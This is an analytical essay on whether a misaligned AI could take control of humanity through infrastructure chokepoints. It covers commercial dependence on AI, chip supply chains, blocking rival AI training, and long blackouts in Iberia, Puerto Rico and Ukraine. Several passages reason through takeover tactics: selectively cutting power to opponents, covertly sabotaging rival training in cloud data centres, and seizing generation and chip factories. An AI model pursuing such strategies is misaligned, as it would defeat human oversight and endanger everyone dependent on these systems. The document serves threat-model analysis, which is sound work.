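An AI may not need to break into infrastructure to control it. The essay *Takeover Not Required*, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published as one author's view, argues that people will give AI systems control of power grids, finance and much else because doing so is profitable. In its example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the recommendations without review. If the AI trades better than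 people, the second firm makes far more trades and far more money. The essay argues that other industries will face the same pressure, and that the first AI powerful enough to threaten everyone will probably already be running many important systems.

Taking them back then does harm. In another of the essay's examples, a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving one hundred lives a week to saving two hundred. One hundred was normal a year earlier, but removing the AI would now mean letting another hundred patients die each week. Each better system makes going back more harmful, and experts will still disagree about whether the danger is real.

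According to the essay, when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The essay suggests that if a single country would not give up electricity for two minutes, rival governments are very unlikely to agree to a much longer and more expensive shutdown of AI. It calls the idea that people could just shut everything down "a fabricated option", meaning something physically possible that nobody should expect to happen.

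The Edison story only weakly supports the essay's argument. Refusing to risk lives for a tribute was sensible, and it tells us little about what people would do under attack. The essay admits that the motive was weaker, but argues that people must share a belief in a threat before they act on it together, and that organised opposition would prevent this. That is plausible while the AI is behaving well, but the chokepoint claim concerns an AI that cuts people off. Once it does so, they can see the threat and have already lost the benefits that made them reluctant to act. For example, a hospital loses nothing by unplugging an AI that has stopped working for it.

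A careful AI would therefore cut people off selectively. It could keep supplying most hospitals and withhold power only from the people organising against it, which would give the hospitals a strong reason to oppose a shutdown. To do this, it would have to hold the grid, because an attacker that has only broken the grid can't choose who gets power.

Some shutdowns also need no wide agreement. Ukraine's distributors switched to manual operation without asking anybody else. After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped the test runs, quarantined the main model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and delayed some of its training. This was about as easy as a shutdown gets, because one company was making decisions about a research model that no customer used, and OpenAI reports that its products kept working. It shows that an owner will sometimes switch off a dangerous system, but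 not that many owners in rival countries would switch off systems their hospitals relied on, or do so before copies had spread elsewhere. A coordinated shutdown is better described as untested than as fabricated, because nobody has yet tried one in an emergency. If the essay is right about commercial pressure, it would also become more expensive every year.

Agreement to shut an AI down would also help much less if people could no longer run the infrastructure without it. Ukrainian staff restored power within hours because their substations still had manual switches and they knew how to use them. A company that has given up both to save money may be unable to restore power after shutting the AI down.

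### The AI's need for workers

Whoever controls a power station has to maintain it, and at present people do nearly all of that work. AI Impacts, a research group, argues from this that an AI that killed all humans would probably doom itself. Power plants need staff and replacement parts. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires a global supply chain with only a few important firms at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten, and engineers pass it on through apprenticeship.

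The essay considers several ways the AI might get around this problem. It might work out how to do all of this itself, but its survival would then depend on skills it had never tried. It might practise first, but an AI learning to make chips or run its own grid would be much easier to notice than one lying about its goals. It might persuade or enslave the people who have the skills, but there are a great many of them, in many countries. Finally, it might not care whether it survives, but then it probably has no long-term goals and so has less reason to seek power.

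Critics thought the essay overstated the difficulties the AI would face. One reader complained that it never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. The essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). One commenter there pointed out that an AI able to kill everybody in an instant would presumably have secured its independence first. Another thought the easiest route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some humans alive, possibly for generations.

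The chokepoint claim doesn't require anyone to die, so it is consistent with an AI keeping people alive to work for it. But depending on human workers would make it harder for the AI to use chokepoints to disempower humanity. Power workers need food, transport and a way to get paid, and so do the people who make their spare parts. An AI that deprived everybody of these things would lose its own workforce, so it would have to keep a large part of the ordinary economy going.

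A clumsier AI might not think of this in time. Another commenter imagines one that seizes computing power, communications and electricity without considering the consequences, and later finds that nobody answers its calls for maintenance. OpenAI's agents made a small mistake of this kind on 4 July, when their heavy traffic crashed the service they were using to communicate. On a large scale, such a mistake could be catastrophic, but the AI would stop working too, and the survivors could rebuild unopposed.

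Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed in early 2026 that forecasters try to predict when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. She thinks this might be possible within five years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed, and the two debated it in an interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

| | Cotra | Lee |
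|---|---|---|
| When AI becomes self-sufficient | more likely than not within 10 years | less than 10% likely within 20 years; median of 50 years; 10–20% chance of never |
| What mainly limits humanoid robots | their intelligence | their hands, durability and repair costs |
| People needed once robots do most physical work | possibly only thousands | far more, perhaps tens of millions |

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to the hundred million or more robots that would be needed. Six years earlier, he had written about small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason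 to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that more capable systems could learn a new job from textbooks and trial and error. She also allows that very intelligent AI might invent tiny self-replicating machines, in which case it would need neither humanoid robots nor today's factories.

Cotra and Lee's disagreement about how many people would still be needed matters at least as much as their disagreement about dates. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with people doing the small amount of remaining work, as in today's almost fully automated factories. Lee thinks that remaining work would be spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile, and the same is true of telephone poles, forests and crawl spaces elsewhere. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI, and Lee agrees, though neither has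 counted. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole production chain and track how the number changes.

Lee seems more convincing about the next few years, because his point about scattered jobs doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. Further ahead, both forecasts are largely guesswork about robots that don't exist yet. But as Cotra says, once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few who are coerced or willing could be enough. If it needed tens of millions, it would have to direct, feed and discipline a population larger than that of many countries. That would amount to governing people, which control of chokepoints is supposed to make unnecessary.

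### Power stations and chip factories

Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and stay firmly in control while depending on humans for important physical tasks. Many dictators have relied on workers who hated them. But dictators also have soldiers and police with reasons to stay loyal, and an AI would need to recruit such people or build robots to replace them. Lee imagines workers who wear cameras and take instructions through an earpiece, and he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

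Like the islanders, the AI has a buffer time for each input it needs. Its only buffer for electricity is backup power, so before blacking out a continent it must first control enough generation to run itself, along with the power lines and fuel supply. A coal plant needs regular deliveries and a crew on site. A solar farm with batteries needs no fuel and fewer visits, so it would be easier to hold, though harder to hide. People who can reach either one can disconnect it by hand. An AI might try to build a base run by its own robots, but its opponents would probably see the construction and attack before it was finished, as *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues.

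The buffer for chips is much longer. If an AI's chips lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, it would lose half of them in three years without replacements, or less than half if most were new. It could therefore shut down the world's chip factories and keep running for some time, even if it couldn't operate any of them.

Operating a chip factory would be far harder than shutting it down. Lee describes thousands of people in Taiwan who each have very specific knowledge, such as the settings that prevent one problem on one machine. If the AI lacks this knowledge, it can't easily tell whether a frightened engineer is doing the job properly. The factory also depends on suppliers in other countries, whose workers can refuse as well. Each side can therefore threaten the other, although the AI can hold out longer than a city without electricity can.

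Until AI becomes self-sufficient, it could cut people off from chips or electricity much more easily than it could hold the systems that supply them, and it could keep people cut off only while its own hardware lasted. Cotra's ten-year forecast assumes that people keep helping to automate the industry for profit, which they would be unlikely to do during a conflict. If an AI needed ten years to learn to make chips and its hardware wore out in six, it would have to win the cooperation of chip workers before its computers failed.

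## Compute and chip factories: stopping people from building a rival AI

Even an AI that couldn't operate a chip factory might be able to stop people from using chips to build a rival. This is the narrowest form of the chokepoint claim. People would keep their electricity, money and telephones, and lose only the ability to train an AI strong enough to oppose the one in control. If only another AI could remove it, the misaligned AI might need no other chokepoint. That is a big assumption, because people who could still unplug its servers wouldn't need a rival AI to remove it.

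Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, popularized the reverse of this idea. In his example, the builders of a trustworthy AI use it to "melt all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips that most AI runs on) so that nobody else can build a dangerous one. He calls the plan unrealistic and offers it as an illustration. The AI would have to destroy the existing GPU farms and keep anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. If people could make more chips, he says, the result would be a brief and expensive delay. One reader asked why the nearest government wouldn't arrest the team and confiscate its AI. A misaligned AI would face similar difficulties, because it would have to deal with the chips already in use as well as new ones, and then with the reaction of their owners.

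### From lithography to data centres

Lithography machines use light to print chip patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Each is as big as a double-decker bus and costs about $400 million, according to cash.ch's *ASML mit Rekordumsatz und optimistischem Ausblick* (2026). ASML shipped 44 of its standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to ship about 65 in 2026. Even after large expansions, the company doesn't expect to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Analysts think China would need ten to fifty years to catch up with today's machines, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

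Stopping ASML wouldn't stop chip production immediately, since chipmakers would keep using the machines they have. But ASML earned €3.3 billion from servicing and upgrading those machines in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that factories would eventually have trouble running without its engineers and parts.

Most AI companies send their chip designs to contract manufacturers. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC, in Taiwan, had 72.5% of that market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. These shares cover all kinds of chips, so they are only a rough guide to who can make the most advanced ones. Samsung can also make advanced chips, but it is still trying to get more working chips out of its newest process, according to UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026). Intel plans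 to introduce a new process in 2028. TSMC's factories were running at close to full capacity, so if they stopped, neither Samsung nor Intel could come close to replacing their output for years.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of up to 16 layers of memory chips stacked beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Without enough of it, processors sit idle. *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026) explains that making one bit of this memory uses the capacity for about three bits of ordinary memory. SK hynix, a South Korean company, makes more than half of all high-bandwidth memory, according to Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. The stacks are built from a type of memory called DRAM, and the wider DRAM market is less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had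 38% of it, SK hynix 29%, the American company Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

Having several suppliers hasn't prevented a severe shortage. Maruccia cites analysts who expect supply to meet only about 60% of demand for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2027. According to Herbst's *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026), the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory products, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will match demand before late 2028. The manufacturers' main new factories won't start production until 2028, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). Kim's *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns* (2026) reports a brokerage estimate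 that Samsung and SK hynix have less than ten days' worth of stock.

In a market this tight, a buyer could keep chips from a rival without attacking anything. SK hynix has already promised more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 to customers under long-term agreements, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026). An AI that ran one of those customers would get chips before any newcomer. Governments could override the contracts, as they directed factories in wartime, but they would first need to know they had a reason to.

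Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, was also in short supply in 2026, but it is probably easier to expand than the earlier steps. An analyst quoted by UDN expects TSMC's extra spending in 2027 to go mainly on equipment for making wafers, because the industry had already been adding equipment for the later stages. Installing finished chips is faster still, provided the building already has enough power. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it took weeks.

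### The chips already in use

So far this supply chain looks like a good chokepoint, because several of its stages would take years to replace. But an AI that controlled every stage would control only the supply of new chips, and many chips already exist.

The research group Epoch AI counts AI chips in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which roughly 12 to 16 million were running. The total had tripled in a year, so most of these chips were nearly new. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total, by Epoch AI's count. Even with ownership this concentrated, the rest of the world would have had the equivalent of around four million H100s running, if it ran the same proportion of its chips.

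To see what four million chips could do, suppose that a rival AI takes 5 × 10^26 computing operations to train, and that each H100 manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then

training time = operations needed / (number of chips × useful operations per second).

With 100,000 chips this comes to 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. With 10,000 chips it takes ten times as long, about four years. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a third of the operations, the times fall to 48 days and 16 months.

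Chip breakdowns start to matter over several years. The table is based on the assumption that nobody can replace a broken chip and that a fixed share of the remaining chips fails each year. The failure rates are also assumptions.

| Chips at the start | No failures | 10% fail each year | 25% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 148 days | 154 days |
| 100,000, with threefold efficiency | 48 days | 49 days | 49 days |
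| 10,000 | 4.0 years | 5.1 years | never finishes |
| 10,000, with threefold efficiency | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

At a failure rate of 25% a year, the average chip lasts about three and a half years. The smaller project needs almost four years of work from each of its chips, so it runs out of hardware before it finishes, however long it waits. This failure rate is plausible, since Epoch AI thinks that a typical AI chip lasts three to six years, though the rate would be lower if many of these chips are retired because better ones have come out, as they may be. The efficiency gain that saves the larger project three months can therefore determine whether the smaller one builds a rival AI at all.

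An AI trying to prevent this run would therefore have to leave its opponents with very few chips. A hundred thousand H100s is less than 1% of what was running at the end of 2025, so an AI that held 99% of the world's chips could still face a new rival within five months. This is the main weakness in the claim that controlling compute would be enough to disempower humanity.

The example overstates the rival's chances in some respects, however. Nobody knows how much training a useful rival would need, and a final training run is only part of the work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other research, not final runs. The chips also have to exchange data constantly, so 100,000 of them in one building are far more useful for training than the same number spread across a thousand universities.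 Such a building would be hard to hide, because if it used as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI's fleet, it would draw about 110 megawatts, as much as roughly 85,000 American homes. The smaller project would need only a tenth of that and might escape notice, which could make it the better choice even though it would be slower.

### China under export controls

American export controls are the best real-world test of how people get around a chip cutoff. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese chipmakers can't buy ASML's EUV machines or the most advanced of its older models.

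China has responded mainly by making its own chips. Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that SMIC makes Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, without EUV machines. SMIC gets far fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC does on comparable processes, and Huawei can't fill all its orders. Nvidia's best chip is about four times as powerful as Huawei's best, according to UDN. China has done better in ordinary memory. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that CXMT nearly doubled its share of the world market in a year and plans a second Beijing factory, which should bring its output close to Samsung's.

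Chinese companies have also relied on foreign chips they already had. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips has fallen to zero. Yet The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories still do most of their training on Nvidia chips. Both can be true, because Huang is talking about new sales, while the laboratories are using chips from earlier years. Smugglers have also brought in modest quantities of chips.

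Better-designed models need fewer chips. V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, has up to a trillion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them at each step. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek to run it on Huawei's Ascend chips. That is good evidence that people can run a large model on domestically made chips, but weaker evidence that they can train one, because the Ascend 950PR is less capable at training. Huawei scheduled a version designed for training for the end of 2026.

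By the end of 2025 Chinese companies had the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s, almost five times as many as at the start of 2024, according to New York Times figures quoted in the newsletter post *Weekly*. OpenAI alone probably used more than that. The research firm Bernstein estimates that China had 14% as much AI computing power as America in 2025 and expects it still to be far behind in 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is more optimistic. He told investors that Chinese chips are only two years behind, that production capacity is the only real problem, and that the shortage should ease considerably in about five years. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. But Liang had reason to sound optimistic in front of investors, and the chipmakers' plan may well slip because it requires such a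 large increase.

The controls have therefore slowed China down a good deal without stopping it. But they are far from a perfect test of the chokepoint claim. Chinese officials privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, so the US controls don't fully explain the fall in Nvidia's sales. The controls also have large gaps. China accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, because its chipmakers are still allowed to buy many older machines. These purchases help China work around the controls, and a hostile AI would try to stop them.

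But China's task is harder than the one people opposing an AI would face. China has to rediscover what ASML and TSMC already know, whereas a worldwide effort would include those companies' engineers. China is also trying to match the leading country across a whole industry, while people who needed only one rival AI might manage with a small fraction of that. A country falling steadily behind the United States still had more than ten times as many chips as the larger project in the example above.

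### Models that people could run offline

People might not have to train a rival AI, because they could use an existing one. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model and run it without an internet connection or the developer's permission. If DeepSeek's V4 takes one byte for each of its trillion parameters, it needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's Rubin, one of its latest chips, has up to 288 gigabytes, so four of them could hold the model with a little memory left over for running it. Many hospitals, universities and army bases could find space for a machine of that size, and an AI could not disable machines that had already been built by cancelling orders at TSMC.

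Open models are also fairly close to the best. According to The Decoder's figures, they trail the leading models by about four months on hacking tasks and about seven months on AISI's simulated company network. Hugging Face relied on one to analyse the July break-in.

The seven-month lag reflects a race in which both sides keep getting new chips and better methods. If the length of hacking tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. If the misaligned AI kept improving at that pace for two more years while open models stood still, it could handle tasks almost a hundred times as long as theirs. That is probably too pessimistic, since people could keep improving an open model with modest numbers of chips, and the misaligned AI would also progress more slowly if it had cut off its own chip supply. Still,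 a downloaded model would help much more against an AI that is slightly ahead than against one that has had years to pull away.

### Keeping the supply for itself

An AI that stopped the world's chip production would also stop its own supply, so it would have to learn to make new chips before its old ones wore out. AI Impacts describes a similar case, in which an AI would doom itself by killing its workers.

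The AI might accept a freeze on chip production if it began with a large lead. Suppose it holds nine-tenths of the world's chips and its rivals hold the rest. If chips on both sides fail at the same rate and nobody makes more, it will still hold nine-tenths after five years, so the freeze doesn't help its rivals catch up in hardware. But it does give the AI a deadline, because its chips will eventually fail. People have less to fear from this because they don't run on chips.

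Instead of destroying the factories, the AI could keep them running and take the chips. That would solve its supply problem, but it would then have to defend the factories and get useful work out of the people in them.

An AI could also act more quietly, leaving the chip industry alone and interfering only where people train AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from a handful of cloud companies. An AI that managed those companies' data centres could let ordinary customers' work run while refusing, slowing or sabotaging any attempt to train a strong rival. TSMC and SK hynix would keep making chips because customers would keep paying for them, so the AI would avoid the harm that the objection predicts. This seems the most plausible form of the claim, and it fits the idea of a ruler whom people barely notice.

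Secret interference could delay a rival for years, but it wouldn't give the AI a lasting way to prevent one. The AI would have to recognise rival projects among a great deal of ordinary work, and some governments would train their models on computers that it didn't manage. If a rival project succeeded, or if engineers worked out why their projects kept failing, the AI would have to act openly against the remaining chips, with all the difficulties already described.

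### Time and capacity after a cutoff

Cutting off chip production alone would do little for several years, because people could keep using the chips they already have. If every chip factory closed and the about 16 million H100s running at the end of 2025 stayed in human hands, more than nine million would still work after five years at a 10% annual failure rate, and almost four million at 25%. Either number is enough for many training runs. People would have far fewer chips if the AI took existing ones too. If it took the cloud companies' chips on the first day, people would start with about four million, and if it could seize or disable nearly everyone's, they would start with almost none.

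Rebuilding the chip supply would also take years. China's experience suggests that a large country can build up substantial production of less advanced chips in perhaps five years, as long as it can still buy foreign equipment. Replacing ASML from scratch would probably take ten years or more, though less if its engineers helped. Chips last three to six years, so there would be a shortage as old chips failed before new factories could replace them. In the early years, training methods that need fewer operations would do more to make up for this shortage than new factories could.

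Meanwhile people could do nearly everything they do now. They would pay more for computers and telephones and would have to ration AI, but farms, courts, armies and parliaments don't need a steady supply of new H100s. People could also keep running the models they had already downloaded, though they might lose the ability to build better ones.

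## Electricity: living through a long blackout

Farms, courts and armies can go years without new AI chips, but they use electricity every day and can store very little of it. The grid stores almost none either, so power stations have to generate electricity as people use it. How long each service keeps running in a blackout depends on its own batteries, tanks and generators.

### What stops, and when

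Trains, lifts and traffic lights stop immediately. So do most petrol stations, which have plenty of fuel underground but need electric pumps to bring it up. Tap water usually lasts longer because many towns store it in tanks on high ground, though refilling them requires electric pumps. The times below are typical but vary a good deal from place to place.

| Service | What keeps it going | Roughly how long |
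|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations | usually nothing | stop at once |
| Home refrigerators | insulation | 4 hours, or 2 days for a full freezer |
| Mobile masts | batteries | 2–8 hours |
| Tap water | raised storage tanks | a few hours to 2 days |
| Hospitals | diesel generators | 1 to several days without refuelling |

The figure for masts is for Portugal and comes from INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, which also says that some critical masts have diesel generators. The batteries' importance became clear in April 2025, when the whole country lost power. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) measured how many phones had no signal. Home internet had failed, so people switched to their phones and overloaded the masts just as the batteries were draining. By evening, more than a third of users had no service. MEO, which had designed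 its mobile sites to last at least six hours, never lost more than about 16% of its subscribers at once. DIGI, a newer operator, lost over 90% of its subscribers within four hours, and most of those subscribers had no service for more than a day.

Governments have responded by asking for larger reserves. Spain plans to require four hours of backup for mobile networks, according to Engadget's *Spain will require carriers to keep mobile networks live during power outages*. A Portuguese parliamentary group wants at least 72 hours for hospitals and nursing homes and 24 hours for other critical sites, as Euronews' *'It felt like the world was ending'* (2026) reports. These reserves would help in another blackout like the one in 2025, but not in one that lasted months.

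### Iberia: a blackout of hours

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the collapse to a combination of causes, mainly that voltage rose faster than anyone could control it.

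Power plants can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Plants disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, and each disconnection raised the voltage further and triggered the next. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. An automatic system then cut off customers to save the rest of the grid. It worked as intended, but its designers had built it for a shortage of generation rather than excess voltage.

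The disconnections spread the blackout, and some plants disconnected sooner than the rules allowed, which made it worse. But disconnecting also protects plants from damage. Because the equipment was largely intact, engineers could restart the grid without first having to rebuild it.

One of the panel's recommendations makes the control premise slightly more plausible. Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch them on by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected when the voltage began to climb. The panel wants this switching automated. That is a sensible protection against accidents, but it would give an intruder more to interfere with unless the owners keep manual controls like those Ukraine's distributors fell back on in 2015.

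### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. Restarting a grid that has no power anywhere is called a black start. It goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers start a plant that needs no outside power. Many hydroelectric stations qualify, since a battery or a small diesel generator is enough to open the water gates.
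2. They use that plant to energise nearby lines and start larger power stations.
3. They reconnect customers a few at a time. Too many at once would slow the generators down, and protective equipment would shut them off again.
4. Each restarted area forms an electrical island, which can run separately from the rest of the grid. Operators match the frequency and timing of neighbouring islands and then join them.
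5. They reconnect the remaining plants and customers, drawing on neighbouring countries if the lines across the border still work.

Portugal restarted its grid from two plants, a hydroelectric station at Castelo de Bode and a thermal one at Tapada do Outeiro. Operators first reconnected customers in steps of about 5 megawatts, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*. The grid company, REN, said that hospitals, security forces, airports and railways would come first. In Spain, Power Peak Digest reports, eight islands (separately powered sections of the grid) were running within three hours. Attempts to start others failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. France and Morocco also supplied electricity.

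Portugal's transmission grid was fully working again shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 a.m. By 7 a.m. 99.95% of Spanish demand was back, according to the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). Recovery might have been faster without two problems the panel found. Voice communications failed at power stations and local grid companies, and solar panels that nobody could monitor or control made the islands (the separately restarted parts of the grid) unstable. The panel recommends a realistic black-start test every three years and at least 24 hours of backup for communications that don't use public networks. Without both, a country with the right plants could still struggle to restart them.

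Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, half of them from accidents with substitutes for mains power, such as generator fumes and candle fires. The full toll was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had about 167 more deaths over three days than expected from earlier years, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had estimated 147 extra deaths, but with a range that includes zero. Over the whole week, the Spanish increase is no longer clear, perhaps because some of those who died were so frail that they would have died within days without the blackout.

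### When the equipment is gone

A black start works only if enough of the grid is still intact. Workers can often replace poles and wires in days or weeks, but large transformers, which raise and lower voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities, take much longer to replace. They can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one to order for a particular site. Before the pandemic a buyer might have waited about a year, but by the mid-2020s the wait was commonly two to four years.

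Utilities keep few spare transformers, partly because each costs millions of dollars and may fit only some sites. The voltages, size, connections and several electrical properties all have to match. American utilities have agreed to share some spares in an emergency. In a government-sponsored test in 2012, engineers drove a set of smaller, more adaptable transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week. With more of these in storage, the time needed to work around lost transformers could fall from years to weeks, although a test at one substation is weak evidence of how quickly a hundred could be replaced at once.

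The buffer-time formula used earlier for the island's diesel also works for spares. Suppose a country has 20 spare transformers, loses four a month to attacks and receives one new one a month. Then

time until the spares run out = 20 / (4 − 1), or about 6.7 months.

If better defences cut the losses to two a month, the spares last 20 months, and at one a month they never run out. So protecting transformers can matter as much as making more of them.

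### Puerto Rico: a blackout of months

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and brought down power lines across the island. Harvard researchers later surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households. PreventionWeb's *Study estimates a prolonged increase in death rate in Puerto Rico* reports that the average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile service. At the end of May 2018, more than eight months after the storm, 13,000 customers still had no power, according to Greentech Media's *Hurricane-Linked Deaths Top 4,600 in Puerto Rico*.

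The government at first counted 64 deaths. It then commissioned researchers at George Washington University, who estimated 2,975 extra deaths between September 2017 and February 2018, as GW Today's *GW Researchers* reports. The Harvard survey's estimate was higher, at 4,645 by the end of December, but its range of 793 to 8,498 is wide enough that the two are compatible. The George Washington estimate is more precise, with a range of roughly 2,700 to 3,300.

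Both estimates include deaths that the blackout didn't cause. Healthcare Dive reports that the Harvard researchers attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted health care and about a tenth directly to the hurricane. Power loss must have disrupted some of that care, but so must blocked roads and damaged clinics. The higher risk of dying lasted longest in the poorest areas, according to Medical Xpress' *Poor, elderly Puerto Ricans faced a persistent risk of dying* (2018). People there could least afford a generator or a move.

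Puerto Rico had about 3.3 million people, so 2,975 deaths is a little under one in a thousand. That is a disaster, but nearly everyone survived an average of twelve weeks without electricity, and local government and courts continued to exist. The island had a great deal of help from the mainland, where the grid was still working. Ships and planes brought fuel, food, generators and repair crews, and many people left the island.

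### Ukraine: years of repeated damage

In Ukraine, unlike in Iberia or Puerto Rico, an attacker has been undoing the repairs. Russia began large missile and drone attacks on the grid in October 2022, having already occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe. Over the first winter of strikes, it damaged about half of Ukraine's large substations. In the spring of 2024, by the Ukrainian government's count, it put another 9 gigawatts of generation out of action, about half of the previous winter's peak demand. The strikes were still going on in the winter of 2025–26.

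A strike in November 2022 cut power to most of Ukraine and disconnected all the nuclear plants the country still controlled. Most people had at least some power again within a few days. After that, Ukraine mostly had too little electricity rather than none, and grid operators rationed it by cutting off districts in turn on a published timetable.

A simple calculation shows how much difference a partial supply makes. Let k be the share of normal demand that the grid can still meet, and e the share that goes to essential users such as hospitals and waterworks, which never lose power. If everyone else takes turns and uses the normal amount when connected, then

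hours of power a day = 24 × (k − e) / (1 − e).

If 15% of normal demand is reserved for essential services such as water, a grid that can meet 70% of demand gives ordinary customers about 15 and a half hours of power a day. At 40% they get 7 hours, at 25% less than 3, and at 15% none. In practice they get somewhat less, because people charge and heat everything they can as soon as the power returns.

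Ukrainians arranged their lives around the blackout timetable. Households charged batteries at night, shops put generators on the pavement, and the government opened thousands of heated shelters where people could charge a phone and get online. Engineers surrounded transformers with sandbags and concrete. Firms and towns also bought small gas generators, solar panels and batteries, which are harder to destroy than one large power station because they are spread out. The economy shrank by nearly 30% in 2022, mainly because of the invasion itself, but it grew by about 5% in 2023 and about 3% in 2024. Ukraine continued to govern itself and fight a major war throughout this period.

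Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid are the best available evidence on denying a country electricity, and they count against the chokepoint claim. Russia has a large stock of missiles and has spent four years trying to keep Ukraine's power off. It has made electricity scarce, expensive and unreliable, and people have died from the strikes and the cold, but Ukrainians can still decide what to do next.

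Ukraine also had outside help that an AI might try to stop. It joined its grid to the rest of continental Europe's in March 2022 and has imported electricity through that connection. Allies sent air defences, money and equipment, including old transformers. Compatibility was a problem because Ukraine's highest-voltage lines run at 330 and 750 kilovolts, whereas 400 is standard in most of Europe.

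### Would a year without power kill most people?

Some American national security writers believe a long blackout would be much worse than any of this. Their usual example is a blackout caused by an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground, which could damage electrical equipment over a large area. Congress set up a commission to study the danger, and the claim most often attributed to it is that 90% of Americans would die within a year. TheBlaze's *For the Record* (2016), for example, presents this as the commission's estimate.

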